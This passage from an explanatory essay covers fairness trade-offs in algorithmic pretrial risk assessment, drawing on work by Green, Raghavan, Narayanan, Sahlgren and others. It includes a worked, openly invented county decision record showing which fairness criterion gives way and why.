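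Green proposes three steps. The first is to diagnose whether the difference between groups reflects a social hierarchy and whether the decision makes it worse. The second is to look for reforms that reduce the difference or the harm. The third is to ask whether an algorithm can help with those reforms, without assuming that it can. For pretrial detention, the reforms might include better access to education, welfare and housing, all of which studies have linked to lower crime. They might also include detaining fewer people. Green cites jurisdictions that stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies and saw no increase in reoffending. An algorithm might help to clear old criminal records or direct support to people who need it.

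The formulas from earlier sections show how much each kind of reform could achieve. The average gap that a calibrated score must have is proportional to the difference in base rates, so reducing that difference from ten points to five halves the gap if the tool separates people equally well. Making the consequence of a flag milder leaves the gap unchanged but reduces the harm it causes. If one group's false positive rate is eight points higher than another's, the tool wrongly flags 80 more of every 1,000 people in that group who would not reoffend. That adds 2,400 days of detention if a flag leads to 30 days in jail, but only 80 unnecessary messages if it leads to a reminder about the court date.

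The second kind of reform therefore doesn't escape the theorem. Raghavan (2024), who helped prove it, notes in *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* that it applies to predictions of who needs support as well as predictions of who is dangerous. The conflict matters less when the predictions are used to offer support, but only if there is enough support to go round. If a programme has 50 places and 500 people need one, a mistaken refusal does serious harm, and the argument about error rates applies again.

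Raghavan also warns that a court can't avoid the conflict by getting rid of the software, because a judge's own predictions are subject to it too, and that a standard set of fairness tests can't serve as a minimum for every system. Almost every tool would fail one of the conflicting tests, so a failure doesn't by itself show that a tool is unacceptable. Narayanan goes further, holding that fairness measures should serve only as diagnostics, which may reveal a problem in the wider system, and never as constraints that a tool has to satisfy.

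Raghavan describes a compromise in which the tool passes some cases to a person. If the cases it keeps have equal base rates in both groups, the tool may satisfy all the criteria on those cases. But the person still has to decide the rest, and the theorem still applies to the process as a whole, which an auditor who checks only the tool's decisions would miss.

### How much can change, and when?

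Green's reforms would take years, but a court has cases to decide this week. To address this difference in timing, Otto Sahlgren's *What's Impossible about Algorithmic Fairness?* (2024) draws on political philosophy to distinguish the hard constraints of logic from the soft constraints of budgets, institutions and habits, which people can change. Unequal base rates are not logically necessary, so if people act together to remove the inequalities behind the data, an imperfect tool may later be able to satisfy criteria that none can satisfy together today. Sahlgren is most hopeful about local settings, because a narrowly defined population is more likely than a whole country to have nearly equal base rates.

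Erman, Furendal and Möller (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Feasibility*, accept the distinction but doubt that it settles much. Almost any ideal becomes achievable if we apply it to a small enough population. A society might prefer a tool that covers more people but leaves some inequality in base rates over one that meets every criterion in a single district. It might also accept less fairness now in return for more later. Erman and colleagues add that people once thought votes for women infeasible, so treating today's obstacles as fixed can lead us to adopt principles that demand too little. On their view, a regulator can use feasibility to identify the available options, but needs a moral argument about the particular case to rank them. Sahlgren replied in *On Feasibility and Algorithmic Fairness* (2025).

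For a regulator, Sahlgren's most useful point is that claims about feasibility need dates. People can check a claim that a housing programme should narrow the difference in base rates by two points in five years. Saying only that equal base rates are feasible doesn't help someone awaiting trial, and the court still needs a rule for the existing difference in the meantime.

### Choosing, recording and revisiting

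The law may require one criterion and forbid a way of meeting another. Green points out that in the United States, setting a higher threshold for black defendants to equalise error rates would in many cases violate the law against treating people differently by race. Experts disagree about which rule to choose within these limits. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman, whose argument Raghavan summarises, thinks calibration concerns what we should believe, while fairness concerns how we act. Hellman therefore looks at the ratio of false positives to false negatives as a sign of how a decision-maker weighs the two kinds of mistake. In ProPublica's figures for COMPAS, there were 1.5 wrong flags for every missed reoffender among black defendants and 0.76 among white defendants. Others reply that these ratios also depend on how many people in each group are far from the threshold, which doesn't show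 how the court treats borderline cases.

The disagreement is about values, so technical skill doesn't give anyone the right to settle it. The people who build the tool can calculate what would be lost under each option. When a public body uses the tool, an elected body or someone who answers to it should choose, as the city of Amsterdam did when it decided which kind of mistake to equalise. Green thinks the decision whether to use an algorithm at all should also be democratic. Raghavan considers private companies a harder case, because they may have neither the expertise to analyse social inequality nor a reason to pay for it. Legislators can partly make up for this by specifying the measure themselves, as New York did.

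Whoever chooses should leave a record that a later reader can dispute. An earlier section described an invented court with calibrated scores and equal error rates, where 78 per cent of flagged people reoffended in one group and 70 per cent in the other. The county's record might look like this:

| Entry | The county's answer |
|---|---|
| Theorem | Chouldechova's identity. With base rates of 50 and 40 per cent, this tool can't have both equal error rates and equal predictive values. |
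| Legal requirement | A county rule limits differences in error rates to five points. No rule mentions predictive values. |
| What gives way | Predictive parity. The gap is eight points, and the limit is ten. |
| Who bears the cost | Judges get less reliable flags for the second group, where 12 of every 40 are wrong, compared with 10 of every 45 in the first. |
| Rejected option | Equal predictive values of 78 per cent. With the same false negative rates, false positive rates would be nearly seven points apart. |
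| Reason | A wrong flag can cost a defendant weeks in jail, and the court can tell judges how reliable a flag is. |
| Who decided | The elected county board, after a public hearing. The vendor supplied figures but had no vote. |
| Next review | In a year, or sooner if a base rate moves by three points, a flag starts to have different consequences, or the law changes. |

Such a record doesn't show whether a particular defendant's score was right, so it can't replace a right of appeal. Narayanan mentions a Dutch system that accused people of welfare fraud in the 2010s, in a scandal that brought down the government. He says the root problem there was a lack of procedural protections, which no choice between fairness measures would have supplied.

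The entry on review needs numbers, because the size of the conflict depends on the base rates. If the first group's base rate fell from 50 to 45 per cent and the error rates stayed the same, 74 per cent of its flagged members would reoffend instead of 78. The gap in predictive values would shrink from eight points to four, and the board could lower its limit from ten points to five.
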